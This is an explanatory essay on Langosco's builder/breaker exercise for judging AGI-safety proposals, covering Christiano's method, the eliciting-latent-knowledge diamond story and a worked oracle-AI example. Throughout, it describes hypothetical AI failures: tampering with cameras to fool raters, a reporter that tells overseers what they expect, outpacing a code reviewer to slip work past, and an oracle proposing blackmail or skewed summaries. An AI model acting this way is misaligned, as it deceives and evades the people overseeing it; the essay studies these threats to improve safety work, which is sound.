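# Lauro Langosco's "An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk"

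## What the exercise is for and where it came from

"An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk" is a short essay that the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco posted on 7 June 2023 to the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. The risk in the title is existential risk, the chance that AGI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of control over the future. Langosco wrote the essay for people who want to form their own view of that risk. They write down a proposal for how humanity might avoid the disaster, then look for a flaw that would make it fail. If they can fix the proposal, they do, and then look for flaws again.

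A proposal may be political, such as an agreement among companies not to build AGI. Many proposals concern alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend, which was Langosco's field. In June 2023 he was a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge. He had given that affiliation in March in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023), a paper on how neural networks come to generalise. In August, Linch (2023) introduced the managers of a charitable fund and still described him as David Krueger's student, with a particular interest in demonstrations of alignment failures.

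He had already led one such demonstration. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental examples of an AI system that keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained a game-playing program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the program still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the program had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

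### Langosco's reason for the exercise

Langosco says that scientists in training develop research taste by testing their intuitions against reality until those intuitions are good. They learn which methods tend to work, how to read an experimental result and when to trust their own proof of a theorem. In 2023 he saw little of this feedback in AGI safety, because AGI did not exist yet and researchers could not test their ideas on it. That made it hard to judge which lines of research were promising, or even which parts of the problem were hard. He granted that safety researchers gain experience in neighbouring fields such as deep learning and mathematics, but he thought that some of the necessary intuitions do not carry over from those fields.

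Langosco's exercise uses flaws found on paper as a substitute for failed experiments. He called it the only way he knew of to train big-picture intuitions about which attempted solutions are more promising, and he likened it to a premortem, in which people assume that a plan has failed and explain why. He expected several rounds to bring out assumptions that the writer had never stated. After enough broken proposals, the same kinds of flaw would start to recur, and those are the hard parts. He was confident that the underlying idea is useful but less confident about the details.

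Langosco also argued, in an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people should think everything through for themselves and trust the community's consensus only as far as they judge it trustworthy. He thought this partly because the field had not yet found all the right approaches and needed people who would contribute new ideas. Accordingly, the exercise counts only a person's inside view, which is their own understanding of the question, leaving aside what other people believe.

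### Christiano's method

The practice of proposing a solution and then looking for ways it could fail is older than Langosco's essay. Its best-known early description in alignment research is Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021). Christiano wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He alternated between thinking up a plausible algorithm for avoiding this and thinking up a plausible story about how the algorithm fails.

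Under the worst-case standard, one possible counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject a proposed algorithm. A counterexample here is a specific situation in which people follow the proposal and it still fails. Christiano called for "plausible" stories of failure, but by that he meant little more than stories that contradicted nothing he knew about the world.

His simplest example starts with a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show after a given course of action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos will earn high ratings. In the failure story, the model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. The search then finds a plan that quietly gathers resources, hacks the cameras and feeds them a fiction more attractive than any future the AI could really bring about. Christiano did not know whether or when this would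 happen, but he thought it was pretty likely eventually. He still gave up on the algorithm as a worst-case solution and moved on to one in which AI assistants help the raters spot what they have missed.

He also scrutinised the failure stories. A later algorithm in the series searches only for models of the world that a human can understand. As a counterexample, he first imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms, but he rejected this story because no computer can simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer itself. He kept a revised version in which the AI's concepts are merely lower-level than people's, or just alien to them.

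Christiano chose such a strict standard mostly because it speeds up research. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and a researcher who demands success in every case can work with very simple ones. The results also do not depend on guessing what future AI will look like. He put the chance of finding a strategy that meets the standard at 25–50%, and hoped that a failed search would at least produce a simple case that showed why. Even if the search succeeded, he expected the practical work afterwards to outweigh the theory by orders of magnitude.

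### The builder, the breaker and the diamond

The names "builder" and "breaker" came in December of that year, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. It describes the method as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train an AI and a breaker looks for a counterexample. The report applies the method to a single problem, which it introduces with a story about a diamond.

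An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It uses a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage to come. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions whose results look best. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look perfect. But the predictor's internal calculations must reflect the tampering, or it could not predict what a tampered camera will show. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The problem is how to train the reporter to answer honestly.

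The builder opens the first round by proposing to train the reporter only on easy cases, because people cannot supply correct answers for the cases that would fool them. In the easy cases, a weak AI runs the vault, and people can see everything it does and label the footage with confidence. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers honestly in these cases will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

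The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but different ones. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show what depends on what, and it can be used to calculate how probable each state of affairs is given the evidence. The people's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space.

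Now the builder has to say which reporter the training should produce in this test case. That reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's results into the people's terms. It finds the point in space where the diamond is, checks whether that point is inside the vault, and answers.

The breaker then describes a different reporter that the same training could produce, the human simulator. It works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that, ignoring the predictor's conclusions about what is really in the room. In the easy cases the people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and the training data don't favour the honest one. If the people ever mislabel a case, the data favour the simulator, because it copies the mistake. In the hard cases the human simulator reports that all is well, while the direct translator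 reports that the diamond is gone.

The builder may still object that the scenario is implausible. Christiano and colleagues admit that no real AI will be one tidy Bayes net. But a predictor could work that way, and if one does, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail". They also don't let the breaker win a round with a wrong answer from the reporter unless the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong and the model knows that it is wrong.

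As with the coin at the end of the level, training could have taught either of two things that agree on every training example but differ afterwards. The fix for the coin is much harder to apply here. Langosco and colleagues could scatter their coins because they always knew where the coins were, whereas the people who label the vault's footage do not know when it is misleading. The builder's next proposal tries to get around this by having a person operate the vault, tamper with it on purpose and label the footage, since the operator knows about the trick even when an observer would miss it. The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons like an ideally thorough human observer, one who checks for every trick a human could think of. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it still misses a trick that relies on physics no human understands. After further rounds,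 the report settles on a sub-problem it calls ontology identification, which is roughly the problem of matching an AI's concepts to people's when the two do not correspond.

### Two versions from 2022

John Wentworth turned the method into a training exercise. He was a mentor in SERI MATS, a programme for aspiring alignment researchers, in the summer of 2022, and he described his teaching in *MATS Models* (2022). In his "Game Tree of Alignment", a group lists strategies, the ways each one fails, patches for those failures, the ways the patches fail, and so on. If a strategy relies on an assumption about the world, the players review the evidence for and against that assumption. Once the tree becomes unmanageable, which Wentworth expected to happen quickly, they look for bottlenecks that appear on many branches. About fifteen participants wrote their tree as one huge nested list in a shared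 document.

Wentworth believed that most newcomers waste years on dead ends or on sub-problems of little value, and he hoped the tree would show them sooner which obstacles keep coming back. He said the tree resembled Christiano's method and cited Christiano as evidence. Christiano had spent years on approaches that Wentworth considered dead ends, then arrived at ontology identification within months of adopting the method. This is one case, and Wentworth was working on essentially the same sub-problem himself, so he had his own reasons to think Christiano had ended up in the right place.

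Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* followed in September 2022. Demski took the game from the report on latent knowledge and remarked that it is to some extent just the ordinary method of philosophy. In his revised version, the builder and the breaker are partners, with the builder guarding against dismissing good plans and the breaker against accepting bad ones. A helpful breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible, and leaves fiddly technical objections until the plan is good enough to merit them.

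He also loosened the worst-case standard. A builder may argue only that a plan will probably work, as long as they state the assumptions that make a counterexample improbable. The breaker can reply that one unlikely counterexample often suggests many others like it, and that together they may be too likely to dismiss. Demski also warned against reading a breaker's "what if" as a forecast. Researchers can worry that an AI might seize control of its own reward signal without believing that it will, because the training does not rule it out.

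His third change was to start with the whole problem. The field had a list of recognised sub-problems but no plan that fitted them together, so a researcher who solved one could not be sure the solution would be useful. He therefore set readers an exercise in which they play the game themselves, with the goal of avoiding existential risk, and once they have a vague plan, check which of its terms they cannot yet define.

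Langosco's exercise is nearly the same. He took the words "builder" and "breaker" from the 2021 report, though he cautioned that he might be using them slightly differently. He noticed Demski's post only after writing his own, and other people then told him about Wentworth's. Demski and Langosco were both building on the same report, so these were not several independent discoveries.

| Version | Scope | Standard | Players |
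|---|---|---|---|
| *My research methodology* | Technical alignment | Worst case | One researcher |
| Christiano and colleagues | One sub-problem | Worst case | Two roles within a research team |
| *MATS Models* | The whole of alignment | Evidence for and against each assumption | A group |
| *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* | The whole problem first, then its parts | Worst case or probable success | Two cooperating roles, or one reader |
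| Langosco's exercise | The whole problem, politics included | A decent chance of success | One person, with critics |

The most important change is to the standard, and it follows from a different purpose. Christiano was looking for an algorithm, so a single conceivable failure was useful information. Langosco wanted to improve the judgement of the person doing the exercise. Under the worst-case standard, that person may well find that every proposal fails and learn little about which ones are more likely to work. Langosco therefore asks for a proposal with a decent chance of avoiding disaster and for flaws that the breaker finds believable. The human simulator would not automatically defeat a proposal under that standard, because the builder could fairly ask how likely training is to produce such a simulator.

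The wider scope includes failures unrelated to how an AI learns. A proposal with a sound training method can still fail because a competitor ignores it or a government does something unexpected. One person can do Langosco's exercise alone with a blank document, but he had run an earlier version as a workshop and considered discussion with other people an important part of the exercise.

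## How to do the exercise, step by step

Langosco calls writing the proposal the builder phase and looking for its flaws the breaker phase. For example, a round could start with the proposal that the leading AI companies agree among themselves not to build AGI, an idea Langosco mentions only in passing.

Participants use only the inside view during the exercise, meaning their own reasoning about whether an idea works. Newcomers will often know that someone smarter and more experienced considers their idea hopeless, and Langosco tells them to set that aside for now. Someone who drops the company agreement just because experts dismiss it won't know whether the problem is checking compliance, rivals who never signed, or something else, and won't notice if the experts' reason stops applying. Participants can still use other people's arguments, and Langosco supplies a reading list of proposals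 and critiques of them, but he wants people to leave out the verdicts. This rule is only for the exercise, and a person making a real decision may have good reason to defer to someone who knows more.

### Writing the proposal

A paragraph is long enough for the proposal, because the detail comes later. Optimists' proposals may mostly describe the world carrying on as it is, but optimists still have to explain how people will know that an AGI behaves as they want, or why nobody builds one. Pessimists look for the most plausible political or technical way to change the present course of events. Anyone who finds "disaster" too broad can choose a specific disaster, and Langosco suggests an autonomous, human-level AGI that breaks out of containment.

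Many people can't think of a proposal. Langosco tells them to write down roughly what they expect to happen if someone develops AGI. If the story inevitably ends badly, they can start with the breaker phase, describing the failure and then looking for something that would have prevented it. They can also borrow an idea from an optimist, or from a published plan such as OpenAI's, provided they see no obvious flaw in it.

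The builder phase is complete when the proposal seems to its author to have a decent chance of avoiding disaster. Langosco gives two different figures for this chance. In the builder instructions, he says that a 5–10% chance of working is great for someone relatively pessimistic, and that an optimist can probably find a proposal with better odds. Later, in his notes on the method, he says that people should try to write down proposals they actually believe in, meaning ones with a chance above 50%, and a pessimist's 10% plan seems to fall short of that.

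Langosco doesn't comment on the discrepancy, but the two figures may measure different things. Beside the 50% figure, he says that people may well expect, in general, to find flaws in most of their proposals, and he reminds them to ignore the fact that more experienced people think the problem is hard. On this reading, the 50% is how convincing the plan looks on its own terms, when its author checks each step and can't find a flaw. The 5–10% is the author's estimate after accounting for everything else they know. For example, a pessimist might find a plan 60% convincing on its own terms, remember that nine of their last ten plans looked just as good before they failed, and put the real chance at about 10%.

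The two-question reading doesn't fit perfectly, because Langosco has already said that only the inside view counts. He may have meant both figures as inside-view estimates, with 50% as the goal and 5–10% as enough to start with. But the two-question reading lets pessimists take part without pretending to be hopeful.

### Finding the flaw

The breaker starts with the part of the proposal that seems weakest, or that they feel least sure about, and describes it in as much detail as possible. Any plausible scenario will do, even if it isn't a correct prediction, as long as it is specific enough to show whether the proposal would work. For example, it might specify which training method a company uses or what a government does.

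The weakest part of the company agreement may be how the companies would know that nobody was cheating. Suppose five companies sign and let each other's inspectors into their data centres twice a year, but one of them secretly rents computers abroad through a subsidiary. The inspectors find nothing. The author could save the plan by adding a whistleblower, or a foreign landlord who grows suspicious and calls the right person. Langosco regards this kind of stretching and twisting as a good sign that the breaker has found a flaw.

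He asks for one or two important flaws that break the proposal and warns against just listing objections. A list of fifteen objections to the company agreement might include a bribed inspector and a solar storm that wipes the records. The author can dismiss each one as unlikely, leave the plan unchanged and learn nothing. The rented computers are harder to dismiss, because the company has a strong motive and hiding them may not be difficult. They also show what a repair would have to do. Many improbable counterexamples can still add up, as Demski points out in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, but then the real flaw is whatever they have in common, and the breaker should write that down.

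The breaker phase is complete when the person has become much more pessimistic about the exact proposal they wrote down. They may still think that some agreement among companies could work. Langosco treats a person who can't find a flaw as stuck rather than finished. He tells them to consider other kinds of failure, or to write up the proposal and get others to criticise it.

### Why other people should attack the plan

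Langosco wants critics because of Schneier's law, the observation that anyone can create a security system that they themselves can't break. The writer Cory Doctorow named the law after the security expert Bruce Schneier in 2004, but the observation is much older. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier quotes Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1864 that everyone even moderately acquainted with deciphering is convinced he can construct a cipher nobody else can solve. Schneier is most concerned that people who fail to break their own cipher then treat that failure as evidence that the cipher is unbreakable, when it may only show how little they know about breaking ciphers.

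Outside critics help, but a plan that survives their criticism can still give its author false confidence. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) described a client with no cryptographic training who desperately wanted to design his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the firm broke the second version in two days, then broke the third. The firm couldn't break the fourth version within the 40 hours in the contract, and the client was happy. Schneier thought he was in a way worse off than before, because the algorithm's flaws were no longer obvious and the client now had a written analysis to reassure buyers. But Schneier also said that most good cryptographic systems became good through the same cycle of breaking and fixing. His example was IPSec, an internet security protocol that specialists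 designed and debated in public from the start.

A proposal about AGI that three friends can't break in an afternoon is in much the same position as the client's fourth algorithm, and may be in a worse one. A cryptanalyst can prove a break by reading the secret message, but a critic of the company agreement can only describe a scenario and argue that it is likely.

Good critics may also be scarce. In an online discussion of a possible tournament for builders and breakers, one participant recalled posting ideas about alignment in the hope that somebody would point out a flaw, sometimes leaving in one they already knew about. Often nobody did. The participant also offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their mind, and nobody tried to claim it. They attributed this to status, arguing that whoever solves alignment will be admired, so builders have a motive to overlook weak points in their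 own ideas. Breakers annoy people, and because most proposals supposedly break easily, breaking one doesn't show special talent. People who will describe a failure in detail, instead of just saying "that won't work", are especially hard to find.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The $1,000 offer was on a profile page, and another participant hadn't known about it. Computer security also has plenty of people who are admired for breaking things, and some companies pay people to find bugs and rank the best finders on public leaderboards. *Show me what you've broken*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, advises people who want to demonstrate competence in alignment theory to think first about exposing flaws in existing solutions. Breaking things can evidently earn status where a community rewards it. Even without such rewards, someone doing Langosco's exercise can arrange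 to trade plans with another person and attack each other's, as one participant in the tournament discussion offered to do.

Criticism is also easier to take with a little distance from the idea being criticized. A friend told Langosco about a research adviser who likes to say "the hypothesis" instead of "my hypothesis". Langosco writes "the proposal" for the same reason, and recommends that readers think of it that way.

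### Repairing a plan and giving up on it

A promising proposal with one serious flaw can still be worth pursuing if the author sees a change that would fix it. For example, the company agreement might become a treaty under which chip makers report every large sale to an inspectorate. That deals with the secretly rented computers, but the plan now depends on chip makers reporting honestly and on governments that may not sign.

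A reader who can't think of a way to repair their plan sends their notes to people who are optimistic about similar ideas. If that fails too, Langosco congratulates the reader on completing the exercise and tells them to start again with a new idea. He gives no rule for declaring a plan successful.

Repairs also add detail to the proposal, which Langosco considers a sign of progress, up to a point. Once a proposal opens with the "37 hoops" that safety research must jump through to stand a chance at all, he says, it's probably time to scrap it. The number is a joke, but arithmetic supports the advice. If a plan needs 37 independent conditions to hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 0.95^37, or about 15%. At 90% each, it is about 2%. Even 14 conditions at 95% each would bring the plan below 50%.

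Real conditions are rarely independent. A government that can make chip makers report their sales can probably also run competent inspections, so the two conditions tend to hold or fail together, and the plan's chance of success is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Some repairs add a backup instead of another requirement. If either the inspections or the sales records would be enough to catch a cheat, having both makes the plan safer.

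Demski allows for this in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He wants a plan to rest on as few assumptions as possible, because each is another way to fail. But he also proposes counting a safety margin, the number of assumptions that can fail without destroying the case for the plan. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each relying on a different pair. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds, so the safety margin is one. An author wondering whether to scrap a plan should therefore count the things that must all go right, regardless of the document's length.

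A commenter on Demski's post saw another danger in repeated repair. If the builder complicates the plan to avoid each speculative failure the breaker raises, after enough rounds they are working in a tiny, contorted part of the solution space. The commenter gave the example of a simple training scheme that rewards an AI for approaching a diamond. A breaker may object that the AI could come to care about the training process instead of the diamond. The commenter would rather investigate the conditions under which that happens, partly by experiment, than invent an extremely complicated scheme to prevent it.

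Demski replied that the builder can answer a counterexample with arguments of that kind, and that players can return to ideas they had put aside. Langosco's requirement that flaws be believable helps prevent needless repairs, but a breaker can be wrong about what is believable, which is a good reason to keep earlier drafts.

### When the rounds teach nothing

Langosco says that people who do the exercise properly will change their minds, or at least fill in a lot of missing detail. Even a successful repair teaches them something about which parts of the original idea hold up. If they go through round after round without changing their minds or adding detail, he suspects one of two mistakes. They may never have believed the proposal would work, so its failure doesn't surprise them. Or they may not believe in the flaws they found, often because they listed many weak ones.

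Either mistake lets people finish with the opinion they started with. A pessimist can feel confirmed after refuting a weak plan, and an optimist can feel confirmed after answering weak objections. Langosco guards against this with a general principle that people are entitled to be confident in a belief only if they would very probably have ended up rejecting it had it been false. Pessimists about AGI therefore have to try hard to find a solution, and people who are optimistic about a proposal have to try hard to break it. In both cases, he says, an important part of the effort is showing the work to others and taking their feedback seriously.

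### Aids for the breaker

A commenter on Langosco's post suggested a way to keep the breaker's scenarios concrete. Before imagining what a superintelligent AI might do, the breaker asks how an actual human would escape from the plan's safeguards or get round them. The commenter noted that this is called threat modelling in computer security. It comes more naturally than guessing at the powers of a superintelligence and is less likely to drift into magical thinking. If no ordinary human could break the plan, the breaker can imagine a human who can make ten copies of themselves, think ten times as fast and write code with superhuman speed and accuracy.

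Ten copies at ten times human speed do 100 person-hours of thinking every hour, or 2,400 a day, which is 60 working weeks. Suppose a company lets an AI write software on a closed network, and a trusted engineer reads every line before it leaves. An ordinary human in the AI's place might fail to slip something past the engineer, but the faster adversary can hand over more than a year's work every day. Even if checking takes a tenth as long as writing, the company needs 30 engineers, each reading for eight hours a day, to keep up. If it employs fewer, they will start to skim. The breaker has found a flaw without assuming that the AI is cleverer than the engineer.

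Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, had already used speed in a far more extreme way. In his story, humanity is the fast mind in the box. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, and a world full of potential Einsteins works out that slow, rather dim aliens are sending it pictures, probably from outside a simulation in which humans live. The humans infer the aliens' physics, persuade them to give access to their internet, and trick one of them into mixing vials that produce self-assembling machines. This takes half a billion years of human time and three alien days. Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. The story also conveys what a vast advantage in speed could achieve, but it is of little use to a breaker, because an adversary with about 170 million years for every alien day would defeat almost any plan. The commenter's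 adversary thinks only ten times as fast as a person, so some plans will survive it, and the breaker can learn from which ones do.

Langosco's instructions don't involve imagining an AI's position. The human adversary won't uncover every kind of flaw. The program in his earlier experiments ran past the coin because it had learned the wrong goal, not because it was trying to outwit anyone.

Another commenter recommended a smaller game that suits failures of this kind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed it in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Karnofsky (2023) explains in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* that they were discussing an AI that learns to imitate an alignment researcher called Alice well enough to do original research. Soares thought that such an AI would very probably learn to pursue power and resources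 before it learned to reliably avoid obviously dangerous actions, such as deploying a bioweapon.

Soares first describes a way in which the AI misbehaves once people use it. His opponent answers with a situation in the training data where an AI with that fault would have shown it and been corrected. Soares then describes a subtler failure, or something else the AI could have learned that still leads to misbehaviour. He wins if the opponent has to resort to exotic and unlikely training data. The opponent wins if Soares has to say that the AI learned unnatural concepts, or if the misbehaviour comes so late that people could already have used the AI for a pivotal act, a step drastic enough to end the danger from other AGI projects. The opponent wins in "hard mode" by relying only on data that people would plausibly produce without having these problems in mind, while in "easy mode" the data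 may come from people who are deliberately trying to prevent them.

Karnofsky's account can be turned into a round of the exercise. Soares might say that the AI has learned to predict Alice as someone who does whatever serves her goals, and has missed that there are things she would never do. The opponent points to the many times when Alice could have robbed someone and didn't. These examples don't correct the AI, because an Alice who secretly wanted to conquer the world wouldn't rob people either, since robbery is a poor way to conquer it. The opponent now needs examples in which Alice turns down a crime that would have helped her and that nobody would have discovered. The players then have to argue about how often such examples occur in realistic training data.

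Soares admitted that the game is tricky, because the players make everything up and can't easily agree on whose claims are less plausible. He was about 85% confident in his view, and said this confidence came from exercises that amounted to playing the game against himself. Karnofsky came away thinking that the danger was plausible but much less likely than Soares believed, and he doubted that Soares had thought it through as well as Soares supposed. Schneier's law also applies to breakers. Someone who plays both sides may find that the attack always wins because they can't think of the best defence.

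## A worked example: an AI that only makes predictions

Langosco illustrates the exercise with a proposal to build an oracle AI, which answers questions or makes predictions but takes no actions of its own. The alternative is an agent AI, which pursues goals by acting in the world.

### Round one: build an oracle

In the first proposal, the developers of AGI build a system that just tries to make good predictions. Langosco's builder expects this oracle to be very useful and worth a lot of money. It has no agency, so it has no reason to act against people.

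The breaker accepts all of this and asks what the developers will do with their oracle. If the runner-up company builds an agent six months later, that agent could cause a catastrophe no matter how careful the first company was. The proposal includes no plan for preventing this, which Langosco calls a critical flaw.

A breaker could instead have argued that the oracle might not be honest, since training might produce the human simulator, which tells people what they would have believed anyway. But fixing that would not stop the runner-up from building its agent.

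At the end of the round, the plan is to build an oracle, but nobody has decided what to use it for. The plan's author had assumed that the world is safe if the leading company's AI is safe, but now knows that the plan must also deal with other people's AI.

### Round two: give the oracle a job

In Langosco's fix, the company trains the oracle to answer questions such as whether a given research programme will have catastrophic consequences. The oracle also evaluates possible actions, such as trying to persuade a particular person to stop the programme. The company learns from the oracle when another laboratory is getting close to a dangerous AGI, and can also use it to work out how to talk that laboratory out of building one.

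Langosco's example ends with this second version, which he doesn't try to break. He says in a footnote that he is somewhat dissatisfied with the example, because the first flaw was so obvious that he didn't need much concrete detail to find it. He says a breaker would usually ask how exactly the oracle is supposed to stop someone from building a dangerous AGI.

The plan now depends on a warning and a conversation, and it assumes that a rival would stop if somebody found the right argument. The repair has left the hardest part of the plan to people instead of the AI. Nobody has yet tested the claim that an oracle has no reason to act against anyone.

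### Round three: try to persuade the rival

Suppose a rival plans to release a powerful agent in the spring. The first company's oracle predicts an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the company asks it how to persuade the rival's chief executive to cancel the release.

The chief executive has strong reasons to refuse. Langosco points breakers to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will beat AIs that only inform human decisions. One reason is that people are slow. Suppose an oracle takes an hour to answer and its owners take nine hours to check the answer and act on it. An infinitely fast oracle would cut the total only from ten hours to nine, while an agent that acts without waiting for its owners could finish in one. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and chess programs play as teams, the humans at first contributed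 a great deal, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiments to run. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data to learn when not to act, it should match or beat any oracle.

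This second argument is weaker, because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible oracle, while a company may be choosing between systems it can train this year. Some researchers think that most of a model's intelligence will come from learning to predict fixed data, with agents built on top. But they still expect companies to build the agents, which is enough for the plan to fail. The commercial argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, reports that the labs are trying to make their AIs agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

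The warning may also change the event it predicts. Gwern's example is route-planning software, which can cause traffic jams by sending many drivers down the same road. The oracle's forecast is accurate only if the chance of catastrophe it announces matches the real chance once people have heard the announcement. Suppose the rival cancels its release if the announced figure is at least 50%, which cuts the real chance to 5%. Otherwise it goes ahead and the chance stays at 80%. The oracle then has no accurate figure to announce, because announcing 80% would cut the real chance to 5%, and announcing 5% would leave it at 80%. If its developers reward it for forecasts that come true, they will penalise it for warnings that prevent a catastrophe.

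Other questions have more than one accurate answer. If investors back the rival only when the oracle predicts success, a prediction of either success or failure can come true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that even a purely predictive AI could effectively choose between such predictions. They also warn against rewarding an AI for its long-term accuracy, because it could do well by making the world more predictable.

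The company can repair its warning by asking instead how likely a catastrophe is *if* the rival releases this agent. The answer can stay at 80% whether or not the rival cancels. But this doesn't help with the advice on persuasion, because there the company wants to know what effect its words will have.

That advice also brings back much of the danger the oracle was supposed to avoid. Gwern quotes Holden Karnofsky, who says that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool displays the action and the agent carries it out. To find the best way to persuade the chief executive, the oracle has to search through possible letters, phone calls and favours, and it may settle on blackmail. People would still have to approve the plan, but they might not see what is wrong with it. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's worry that the summary they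 read could leave out an important drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that an AI looking for the best plan within its owner's resources will find that it is one of those resources. In this example, the highest-ranked plan might be to let the oracle conduct the negotiations.

Langosco's version also includes a milder request, to evaluate actions that people suggest. People do most of the searching if the staff draft ten approaches and the oracle estimates the effects of each. But if the oracle ranks ten million, the top-ranked one is likely to be a plan nobody would have thought of, or a bad plan that the oracle overrates.

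After this round, the plan is an oracle that answers conditional questions about dangerous projects and assesses short lists of ideas written by people. The original plan was based on the assumption that answering any question is safe. The round showed that keeping the oracle safe means using it for less, while the rival gains more from its agent as agents improve.

### Round four: borrow a published plan

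An author who has run out of repairs can turn to a current proposal of the same kind. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, calls his version Scientist AI. In June 2025 he launched the non-profit LawZero to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The Canadian and German governments have since provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

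Bengio explained the design in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The developers start with much the same text that companies use to train chatbots, but they label most of it as things people have said. "The Earth is flat" becomes "somebody wrote that the Earth is flat". They present only a small set of statements, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. The model learns to explain why people wrote what they did and to estimate the probability that each claim is true. It may explain flat-Earth claims as the product of a false belief that a group of people share. Users ask their questions in the form reserved for facts, so that the answer is about the world and not about what a person would say.

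The model's estimates should approximate a Bayesian posterior, which weighs each explanation by how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Bengio and his co-authors argued in 2025 that this weighting disfavors hidden goals. Describing such a goal would make an explanation longer, and every ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable before accounting for the data. The developers also never reward the model for what happens after they release a prediction.

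In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that covers part of the safety case. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with a filter on its answers, would raise the chance of a specified harm above a chosen limit. They then group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

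Those two numbers are invented, and the paper gives no measured values. It argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, which few predictors would give by accident, and that *C* should be small because nothing in the training favours the dangerous predictors. The theorem follows easily from these two claims, so a breaker should attack them.

The paper also proposes a way to handle self-affecting predictions. If several forecasts would each come true if announced, software outside the predictor chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria, such as the least predicted harm. If none would, the software can choose the forecast with the smallest error. In the example of the spring release, announcing 49% would be off from the real chance by 31 points and announcing 50% would be off by 45, so the software would choose 49% and the rival would go ahead.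 Asking the conditional question is still the better fix.

#### What Scientist AI does about the rival

The theorem doesn't address the flaw from round one. It covers only the harm that a prediction adds compared with giving no answer, and the rival's agent can do its damage whether or not the system answers. The paper also treats silence as the cautious choice and says that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis. A system meant to warn of a rival's AGI is in that situation. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

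Bengio has proposed two other responses to the rival. A company with an untrusted agent could use the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the harm each proposed action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues also argued in 2025 that only global coordination can end the race to build agents, and hoped that countries would agree more readily if they had a safer way to get the benefits of AI. In an earlier text, quoted in *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists*, Bengio conceded that his approach does not solve the political problem of getting everyone to follow it.

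Bengio has since added an agent to the plan. In the April interview, he said the world is "demanding and building" agents, and that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose its actions accordingly. Planning of this kind was the objection in round three, and it is now part of the design. Bengio's main worry is that a clever agent could find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He wants the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and to reject questions it can't answer reliably. He believes the same mathematics can give the agent similar guarantees, but the July theorem covers only the predictor.

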